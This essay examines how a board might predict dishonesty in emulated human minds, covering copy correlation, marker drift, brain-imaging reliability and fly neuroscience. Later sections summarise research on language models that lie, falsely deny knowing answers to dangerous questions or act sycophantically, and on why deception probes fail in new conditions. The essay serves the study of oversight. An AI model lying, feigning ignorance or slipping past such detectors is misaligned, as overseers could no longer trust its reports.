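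Which workforce is safer depends on how many dangerous members it takes to cause a disaster. If one member could leak the key to every client's account, the workforce of different people is riskier, because it almost certainly has at least one dangerous member, compared with a 5 percent chance for the copies. The copies are riskier if taking over the company requires half the workforce. The chance that enough of them are dangerous is still 5 percent, while the chance that even a tenth of the different people are dangerous is less than one in a million.

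Many ordinary safeguards against fraud depend on people being different. Banks often require two signatures on a large transfer. If one person in 20 is dangerous, two randomly chosen signers would both be dangerous in only one case in 400, but two copies of the same person would both be dangerous in one case in 20.

A company could reduce the danger by using more templates. With 50 copies each of 20 people, the expected number of dangerous emulations is still 50, but the chance that they make up half the workforce falls to about one in a hundred million. This assumes that the screening fails independently for each template, which might not be true if a skilled liar discovers how to pass the interview and tells the other applicants.

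Copies also provide much less evidence about markers than the same number of different people would. If 10,000 copies of a man with a slow pulse handle money honestly, the board has learned a lot about him but has only one data point about slow pulses. The template's file cannot separate honest copies from dishonest ones, because all the copies share it, so its AUC within the group is exactly 0.5.

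Copying gives the board one advantage. If one copy steals, the board has a reason to suspend all the others, whereas a theft by a stranger doesn't make his colleagues any more suspect.

### How copies grow apart

The all-or-nothing calculation holds only at the moment of copying, because each copy then has its own experiences. The board needs to know how quickly the copies' dispositions diverge, unless the operator keeps returning them to a saved state, as Shulman proposes.

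Identical twins are the nearest human comparison to copies of an emulated mind. In Karl Otto Christiansen's study of Danish twins, published in the 1970s, both men had a criminal record in about 35 percent of the identical pairs in which at least one did, compared with 13 percent of such fraternal pairs. Counting individuals rather than pairs, a man whose identical twin had a record had one himself about half the time.

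Even that degree of similarity would leave most of the danger in place. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies in whether they are dangerous, the standard deviation of the number of dangerous ones among n copies is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where p is the 5 percent chance that any one of them is dangerous. If one Danish man in ten had a record, the twin figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.47. With 1,000 copies, the standard deviation would then be about 150, more than 20 times the figure for different people. At ρ = 0.1 it would still be about 69. Copies would have to become almost as different as strangers before the board could treat them as separate risks.

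Individuals can also come to differ without different genes or an obviously different environment. Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice*, kept 40 genetically identical mice together in a large enclosure with several levels and tracked their movements for three months. Over time, the mice differed more and more in how widely they explored. Those that explored more tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory.

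Both comparisons are imperfect because twins and inbred mice share genes, while copies share an entire brain state, including memories. Identical twins never had the same brain, since they grew in different positions in the womb and later made different friends. Copies start out identical and already have an adult character, so they should be much more alike than twins at first. But a fast copy could live for centuries in a job unlike any of the others', which is longer than any twins have had to grow apart. The result from the mice may not apply if the engineers' model cannot grow new neurons.

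Divergence would not always make the group safer. Some copies of an honest template could become dishonest, and the 95 percent chance of no dangerous copies does not account for this. If one operator puts the same pressure on every copy, they may all change in the same direction and remain as alike as before.

### How soon a reading goes stale

A marker reading taken at the moment of copying describes every copy equally well on the first day. How long it stays useful depends partly on how stable the marker is in people. The findings of Grødem and colleagues suggest that a reading of brain volume would stay useful for decades, since healthy adults mostly keep their rank until about age 60. Brain activity measured during a task is less reliable. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 90 experiments, Elliott and colleagues found that its average test-retest reliability was about 0.4, where 1 would mean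 that a second scan ranked people exactly as the first had. A weak cingulate response in one scan may therefore be a poor guide to the response in the next, even before anyone copies the brain.

Even a stable marker can stop predicting conduct. Asikin, Visontay and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Age Gap Associations with Externalising Behaviours in Youth*, estimated brain age in about 10,500 American children aged 9 to 11, and caregivers then reported on the children's aggression and rule-breaking each year for seven years. Children whose brains looked older than their actual age had slightly more problems at first, but the difference had largely disappeared by 17 or 18. The initial link was very weak, and children with more problems were more likely to leave the study. Children change faster than adults, so a reading from an adult would probably stay predictive for longer. But an emulated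 mind running at a thousand times human speed would go through seven years in about two and a half days.

The opposite problem could arise if the engineers left the growth and shrinkage of tissue out of an emulation. The volume of each brain region would then never change, however much the emulation learned. A board that measured the volume again after a century would get the same number and might conclude that the emulation was the same person, even though its character could have changed completely through changes in connections that the measurement doesn't capture.

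Suppose the correlation between an emulation's present disposition and its disposition when copied falls by a fifth every ten subjective years. A marker that began with a correlation of 0.10, about the same as resting heart rate, would fall to 0.03 after 50 subjective years, or 18 calendar days. The rate of decline is invented, but any steady decline would make the file useless well within a calendar year. The board should therefore set an expiry date for its approval in subjective time.

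### Measuring the drift

An experiment with emulations could measure the effect of ageing and the rate of divergence. Researchers would need templates scanned at different ages and several copies of each. Half of the copies' brains would age as a human brain does, and the other half would be held at the age of the scan. Within each half, some copies would do the same job and others different ones. Every ten subjective years, auditors would check what each copy had done, and researchers would measure its markers again.

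If misconduct fell equally in both halves, experience would be the likely cause, and holding the brain at 25 would do no harm in this respect. If it fell only in the half with ageing brains, the board should expect an emulation with an unchanging brain to keep the risk it started with. The similarity between copies of the same template at each audit would give ρ, and the correlation between the original file and later conduct would show how quickly the file lost its predictive value.

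Fifty subjective years would take less than three weeks, but recruiting the templates could take much longer. The researchers would need about 780 different people, however many copies they made of each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 between a marker and conduct. They could begin part of the work now by measuring the resting pulse and cingulate response of the same adult volunteers every few years. They could then test whether the oldest reading still predicted conduct after accounting for the newest.

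## How much better a predictor full access could give

The operator of an emulation could take new readings from every simulated neuron each day, rather than rely on a medical file that goes out of date. This full access has three possible advantages over a brain scanner. The operator could measure a familiar marker with almost no error, measure features that no scanner detects, and change one of those features to see whether behavior changes too. For now, estimates of the benefit have to come from large brain-imaging studies and from research on fruit flies and artificial neural networks.

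### What perfect measurement would add

Random error weakens any correlation between two measurements. A measure's reliability is 1 if a repeat test would rank people exactly as the first did, and 0 if the two rankings would be unrelated. A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out more than a century ago gives the effect:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of marker × reliability of criterion).

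Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.15 between a brain measure and antisocial conduct, and the measure has a reliability of 0.5. A perfect measurement would raise the correlation to 0.15 / √0.5, or about 0.21. The marker would then account for 4.5 percent of the variation in conduct instead of 2.3 percent. If half the people in the study were antisocial, its AUC would rise from about 0.58 to 0.62.

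Errors in measuring conduct lower the correlation just as much as errors in measuring the marker. If the measure of conduct also has a reliability of 0.5, removing the error from both measures raises the correlation to 0.30 and the AUC to about 0.67. Staged tests could measure conduct more reliably than an arrest record does, but for a marker like this one, better measurement could never raise the AUC above that.

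Measuring the template's cingulate response more reliably could make it a better predictor, since measures of brain activity during tasks have an average reliability of only about 0.4. If the AUC of 0.57 from the first New Mexico study were right, perfect measurement would raise it to about 0.61. However, Allen's larger study found no clear relation in men, and better measurement would not help if the true correlation is zero.

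An operator could get close to a perfectly reliable reading by repeating the test and averaging the results. The average of k readings, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so ten readings with a reliability of 0.4 give 0.87. Restoring the copy before each test would avoid the boredom and practice effects that a living man would show by the tenth letter task. However, all ten readings would measure his response on the same morning. If the template's response varied because he sometimes slept badly, the operator would need files saved on different days.

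Repeating a measurement also removes only random error. If police catch impulsive offenders more easily than careful ones, measuring a marker perfectly will predict more precisely who gets caught.

### Large studies of brains and behaviour

Most correlations between brain scans and behaviour are weaker than 0.15. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data on about 50,000 people from three large studies. In 3,928 children, they correlated the thickness of the cortex and connectivity (how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together) with 41 measures of background, ability and mental health. The median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1 percent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that was replicated in a second group of children was 0.16.

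These results helped explain why the findings of earlier studies had conflicted so often. The typical imaging study had about 25 participants. With so few, chance alone can move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two studies of the same question can produce opposite results.

Measurement noise does little to explain why brain structure is a weak predictor. Cortical thickness had a reliability above 0.96, and the questionnaire about children's emotional and behavioural problems had one of 0.94. By Spearman's formula, perfect measurement would raise a correlation of 0.06 between them to about 0.063. Connectivity was noisier, with a reliability of 0.48 in these children, but perfect measurement would still raise a correlation of 0.06 to only about 0.09.

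Combining many brain features into one prediction worked better. The best combination reached a correlation of 0.39 in new children, but it predicted intelligence based on acquired knowledge, and predictions of mental health were generally weaker. Across all the combined predictors, the average correlation fell from 0.46 in the children used to build them to 0.17 in others. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that studies combining features in this way don't always need thousands of people to produce replicable results, but a replicable predictor can still be weak.

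Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how the length of brain scans affects predictions of people's traits. With 14-minute scans of 200 people, predictions of general mental ability correlated at 0.33 with the real scores. Scanning 200 people for 58 minutes raised the correlation to 0.40, but scanning 700 people for 14 minutes raised it to 0.45. For many traits, the benefit of lengthening scans declined after 20 to 30 minutes.

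Predictions of one measure of aggression improved steadily with more people but not consistently with longer scans. Ooi and colleagues suspect that for some traits the relation between brain and behaviour shifts during a session, and they note that people's arousal changes in the scanner. If so, a continuous recording of an emulation would be of limited use unless researchers knew which moments to examine, since the ten seconds after an insult might reveal more about aggression than a quiet morning.

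Better records of behaviour may improve prediction more than better scans would. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added random noise to test scores that had a reliability of about 0.9. Brain connectivity predicted 23 percent of the variation in overall cognitive ability with the original scores, but only 12 percent once their reliability had dropped to about 0.6. Spearman's formula would predict a fall to about 15 percent. The extra loss probably occurs because a model trained on noisy scores fits some of the noise.

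Tests of self-control are often that noisy. Gell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 such tasks in which the median reliability was 0.61, but only 0.31 when researchers collected new data on the same tasks. Some of the field's weak results on impulsive people may therefore reflect poor tests of impulsiveness, which repeated trials with copies could fix.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the weak predictions that Radecki and colleagues found. The surface area of the prisoners' cortex predicted about 5 percent of the variation in total psychopathy scores and 8 percent of the variation in callous and manipulative traits alone. In the past, when two assessors on their team rated the same interview, their scores agreed very closely, with a coefficient of 0.96. If the scans were equally reliable, removing all the measurement error would raise the 8 percent only to about 9. Brain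 structure predicted neither of the two empathy measures, but these came from the prisoners' own answers to a questionnaire, which may be a poor guide to how they treat people.

For brain structure, then, full access would have to help mainly by revealing what scanners miss. Each block of tissue in the prisoners' scans had a volume of 1.3 cubic millimetres, which would hold about 20,000 neurons at the density of the largest piece of human cortex mapped so far. Two men's brains could look identical in such a scan and be wired very differently.

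### What finer access has found in flies

No one can yet compare the complete wiring of many people with their conduct, but neuroscientists have compared single circuits with behaviour in individual flies. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) tested flies one at a time in an arena with two black stripes on opposite sides, which the flies tried to approach but could not reach. Some flies walked narrow, straight paths between the stripes, and others wandered. A fly that walked straight on one day usually did so on later days, with correlations of about 0.75 between tests. The difference did not run in families, since the offspring of straight walkers varied as much as the offspring of wanderers.

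The researchers traced part of the difference to a group of visual neurons that connect the two sides of the brain. Chance events during development give some flies more of these connections on one side than the other, and the more lopsided flies walked straighter. In 103 flies, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.67, so the wiring accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in how straight they walked. The correlation disappeared when the researchers silenced the neurons, and flies walked straighter when the researchers made them more asymmetrical.

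The study compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 features of the neurons, and the largest of the 1,332 correlations is likely to be an overestimate. But with 103 flies, chance would rarely produce one above 0.4. Some of the unexplained 55 percent is day-to-day variation. After correcting for that with Spearman's formula, we find that the asymmetry accounts for about 60 percent of the lasting differences between flies, which leaves about 40 percent to other causes.

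A human connectome would presumably contain accidents of development too. Neither a DNA test nor a history of the template's childhood could show them. No one knows whether any of them affects honesty.

In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) studied a behaviour that was harder to predict. They let genetically very similar flies choose between two unpleasant smells, then recorded their brain activity at two stages of smell processing. The activity of the cells that detect odours accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in preference, which could easily have been chance. One pattern in the activity of the next cells in the chain accounted for 15 percent of the variation in the 47 flies used to build the model, 31 percent in a separate test group, and 20 percent overall.

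Churgin and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation the activity would have explained without measurement error or drift. Their best estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 6 to 90 percent, so the estimate is very uncertain. They had recorded from only five of about 50 clusters in the fly's first smell centre, and some of the missing information could lie in the others or deeper in the brain. A structural measure, the density of a protein at the synapses, seemed to account for 22 percent of the variation in the first 22 flies but only 9 percent in all 53.

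These figures are several times larger than the 8 percent found in prisoners, but the behaviours are much simpler. A choice between two smells depends on a known pathway, and the researchers recorded from the middle of it. Nobody knows where in the human brain to look for a willingness to steal from a client.

Both fly studies also relied on finding the same neurons, or the same clusters of neurons, in every fly. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes exceptions found among more than 6,000 fly brains, including one with two copies of a neuron that normally has only one on each side. According to the same paper, full wiring data will cover relatively few flies for the foreseeable future. If the template's connectome had a similar oddity, the board could not tell whether it mattered, or even whether it was rare, without many other human connectomes for comparison.

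Full access to an emulation would also give perfect readings of everything the engineers put into it, including their guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data on both the wiring and the activity of the same brain are exceptionally rare, and that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings. Two versions of the emulation could therefore match every recording of the original brain, yet differ in the strength of millions of synapses and behave differently when offered a bribe.

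### Reading and altering artificial networks

Anyone who has the files of an artificial neural network, such as a language model, already has full access to it and can inspect and change its internal values. Researchers have used this access to look for signs of deception, which is close to the conduct the board fears.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal values. At each of its layers, the model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers collect these lists while the model is behaving honestly and while it is behaving deceptively, and calculate

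direction = (average list when deceptive) − (average list when honest).

Researchers score a new statement by multiplying each number in its list by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. A higher total suggests deception. Another method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the two sets of examples. Researchers can also add the direction to the model's internal values as it writes, which is called steering, and check whether the model becomes more deceptive.

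Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on a small Llama model with 306 true facts, such as the reclassification of Pluto. Each fact appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. They cut off the last five words so that the model's text was identical and only its apparent intention differed. The probes were nearly perfect on facts left out of their training. On other kinds of test, such as stories in which a character has a reason to lie, the best pooled AUC was 0.722.

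The same study found that logistic regression detected deception better than the difference between the averages did, but adding that difference changed the model's behaviour more. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An operator who found an accurate predictor of deception in an emulation therefore could not assume that editing it would make the emulation more honest.

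### How probes fail in new situations

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected new cases of strategic deception with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. Its own probes, trained only on a model following its instructions, averaged 0.376 outside their training conditions across four models, which is worse than guessing. The word "aliasing" in its subtitle suggests an explanation. If a model always gives the true answer during training, a probe can learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two differ only when the model lies.

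In one set of experiments, a probe trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples reached an AUC of 1.000, while the other probes had scored close to zero. So the information had been in the model, but the other probes' training examples had been too narrow for them to learn which signal to use. In another comparison, two probes were both perfect on new examples of the familiar kind but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same unfamiliar trials. A board that checked them only under familiar conditions would have had no reason to prefer either.

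A company that scans only people of good character would have trouble training a reliable predictor of dishonesty, because it would need emulations that sometimes act dishonestly, in as many different ways as possible.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on lies that four language models had produced themselves. The hardest lies to detect were false claims not to know the answer to a dangerous question. On a large Llama model, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive. A probe trained in the same way but applied to the middle layer was good at ranking these lies above honest answers. However, it caught none of them at the standard threshold, which the researchers had set to flag only 1 percent of ordinary answers.

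Al Zami and colleagues looked for a more general sign of deceit by having the models play characters. An earlier team had subtracted the average internal state of seven honest characters from that of eight deceptive ones. To these, Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who falsely deny knowing things and six honest counterparts. On three of the four models, the resulting direction in the model's internal states carried over to other kinds of lie better than probes trained on a single kind. But its improvement on false denials came largely from wording, and a version built from the new characters alone flagged almost every "I do not know", true or not.

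They then tried to separate the information a model has from the answer it gives. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same denial of knowing the answer. The difference between the model's average states in the two cases distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. An emulation's operator could run a similar experiment by asking copies about things the template certainly knew. However, this would detect a particular lie, and an emulation that had not yet thought of stealing would have no plan to lie about.

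Al Zami and colleagues tested six lie detectors. At a cutoff where 1 percent of honest answers raised an alarm, no detector caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, a detector with those rates would raise about 22 alarms for every lie it caught.

A detector that is weak at catching single lies could still give a useful measure of character over many statements. Over 10,000 statements, an honest emulation would trigger about 100 alarms, and one that lied in 1 percent of its statements would trigger about 146. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But this works only if all honest emulations have the same rate of false alarms. An honest emulation whose way of speaking set off the detector 1.5 percent of the time would trigger 150 alarms and look worse than the liar. This is a realistic worry because some of these detectors respond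 to wording.

Specialised detectors may do better. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing which kind of deception to look for. The wording of the instructions used in training accounted for 70.6 percent of the differences in the probes' performance. A board worried about embezzlement should therefore ask for a predictor trained on embezzlement, though the choice of training examples might still matter most.

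### Directions for character

Some researchers look for lasting traits instead of single lies. *Steering at the Source* (2026) extracts a direction for an "evil" persona, defined as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", with hatred of humanity and satisfaction in people's pain. This direction is the closest match in artificial networks to an antisocial disposition, but the definition describes the exaggerated malice of a film villain. A fund manager who steals from his clients to buy a bigger house, and feels somewhat sorry for them, might score low on it.

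Different directions can also have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering two models toward critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, made them less sycophantic. The best role had 68 percent of the effect of a direction designed specifically for sycophancy on one model and 98 percent on the other, even though the role and sycophancy directions were quite different. The study did not test other kinds of misconduct. If several unrelated changes can make a mind less eager to please, finding one that works does not show that it is the trait itself.

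These directions also come from role-play. An operator could ask one copy of an emulation to think like a swindler and another to think like an honest clerk, but the difference between them might reflect acting, since a good actor can play a murderer without becoming more dangerous.

### How far the parallel goes

Language models and brains both spread information across very large numbers of simple units, and an emulation's operator would have the same complete access to it that these researchers have to their models. The results therefore suggest that full access does not guarantee a predictor that works in new situations, but they are a poor guide to how accurate a predictor for emulations would be.

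Most of these studies compare different states of one network, such as the same model telling the truth and lying, whereas the board has to compare different people. A direction found in one network does not carry over directly to another, and Al Zami and colleagues had to rebuild theirs for each model. Emulations of two people would have different numbers of neurons and different connections, so a predictor trained on one brain would need a way to find the corresponding features in the other. Clusters of cells can be matched from one fly to another, but nobody has found a neuron-by-neuron match between two human brains.

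A language model also processes each word in a fixed series of steps, which gives researchers an obvious place to take a reading. Brain activity loops back on itself continuously, and a resentment that leads to theft may build up over months in the strengths of synapses without showing in brain activity at any one moment. But human motives may be more stable than those of a model that plays whatever character a user asks for, which could make them easier to read.

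### Too few people with known outcomes

Researchers have to train a predictor on people whose conduct is already known. With complete scans, they would have billions of variables for each person but probably no more than a few hundred people. When variables outnumber people, some weighted sum of the variables will almost always separate any two groups perfectly. If researchers labelled each of 100 templates "honest" or "dishonest" by tossing a coin, they could still find a formula that reproduced all 100 labels, but it would do no better than chance on a new template.

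The remedy is to test the formula on people whose data were not used to build it, but that takes more people. Suppose researchers held back 20 dishonest and 20 honest templates and found an AUC of 0.70. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86, or from almost worthless to very good. Tortora, Meynen and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice*, warn that small samples tend to inflate accuracy estimates and cite a recommendation of at least several hundred observations.

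Making a thousand copies of each template would not solve this problem, because it is like scanning each person for much longer. In the model that Ooi and colleagues fitted to their imaging data, the uncertainty in a prediction has two parts, one proportional to 1/N and the other to 1/(N × T), where N is the number of people and T is the scanning time for each. More scanning time shrinks the second part toward zero but leaves the first unchanged.

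Scanning after death has the advantage that each template's human life is complete. Researchers could look up all his convictions, interview his former colleagues and perhaps audit his accounts. A man who died at 80 would leave about 60 years of adult conduct to study, whereas the New Mexico study followed its prisoners for no more than four years. But the record would still miss anything he had successfully hidden and how he behaved as an emulation.

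### Seeing everything and understanding little

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip whose workings are already known. They simulated the chip, which was used in several early home computers and games consoles, running three video games. They recorded the activity of its 3,510 transistors, looked for correlations, and removed transistors one at a time to see what failed. Some removals stopped only *Donkey Kong* from running. Those transistors perform basic operations that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Even with complete data, the methods found patterns but did not reveal how the chip works.

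An operator might find a group of neurons whose removal stopped an emulation from stealing. Those neurons could be part of a dishonest motive or help the emulation remember account numbers.

Jonas and Kording urged caution in extending their result from chips to brains. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and evolved systems are not organised like engineered ones. Artificial networks are arguably a better comparison, and experiments on them have had more success, since adding a direction often changes behaviour roughly as intended. A more basic reply is that the board needs only a forecast, not an explanation. Doctors used some drugs successfully for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

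That reply holds only while conditions stay the same. The two probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986 predicted equally well until the situation changed, and someone who understood what each detected could have predicted which would fail. The board is considering an emulation because it may face situations that no human has faced, so the board needs some understanding of why its predictor works. There is no agreed method for getting that understanding from neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field also lacks standard criteria for judging the quality of an emulation.

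For this reason, the ability to alter variables may be the most valuable part of full access. *From associations and predictions to perturbations and mechanisms*, a commentary on the work by Ooi and colleagues, describes correlations as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments. If a supposed sign of greed predicts theft, and weakening it reduces theft in several unrelated jobs, the board has better reason to trust that sign in the next job.

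### Events outside the brain

Even a perfect test of disposition could not predict exactly who will steal, because stealing also depends on opportunity. Suppose 10 percent of emulations would take money from an unguarded account, and each has a 20 percent chance of coming across one in a given year. About 2 percent of emulations will steal that year. The test would flag every potential thief and predict who steals that year with an AUC of about 0.96, but four out of five of those flagged would steal nothing, and the test would account for only 18 percent of the variation in who stole.

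The board could accept that, because it wants to keep out people who would steal if they had the chance. The result matters more for anyone judging a predictor by its published figures, because a low share of explained variation may mean that the predictor is poor or that opportunities arise mostly by luck.

With full access, an operator could predict an emulation perfectly by running an exact copy with the same input and random numbers. But he would have to know every email, price and phone call in advance, which means predicting the other people and emulations who produce them. A small difference between the two runs might also change a close decision. The operator can still try out many possible futures, which amounts to running more staged tests.

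### A test on unfamiliar people and jobs

Researchers could begin with artificial networks. One team could train several hundred networks from different starting points, so that their weights differed, and give half of them a hidden tendency to falsify reports under certain temptations. A second team would have full access to all the networks but would be told the tendencies of only some. It would have to predict which of the others had the hidden tendency before anyone tested them in situations unlike those in training. A third team would make the same predictions from the networks' written output alone.

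Full access might not give a better predictor. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that their detector would have come 16th of 30 in an existing lie-detection competition. In one section, entrants could inspect the models' internal values, but the winner relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

The corresponding experiment with emulations would need templates who had led honest and dishonest lives. Researchers would train a predictor on some of them, then apply it without further changes to templates it had never seen, in jobs unlike any used in training. They could test whether its AUC was above 0.67, the limit calculated earlier for a weak marker measured without error. If its true AUC were 0.80, they would need to hold back about 46 templates who later did harm and 46 who did not to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference. Training could require many more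 templates. In the imaging studies that Ooi and colleagues analysed, 30-minute scans of about 900 people gave 80 percent of the best achievable accuracy, and reaching 90 percent took about 2,500 people.

The researchers should also make the same forecasts from the medical files and from a few hundred staged trials. If the predictor worked for new people in familiar jobs but failed in new jobs, the critic would be right about circumstances, even with full access. If it forecast no better than the staged trials, reading the emulation's state would have added nothing to what its behaviour already showed. The most informative cases would be emulations that passed every trial and later stole. A predictor that identified them in advance would have found something that neither the files nor the trials contained.
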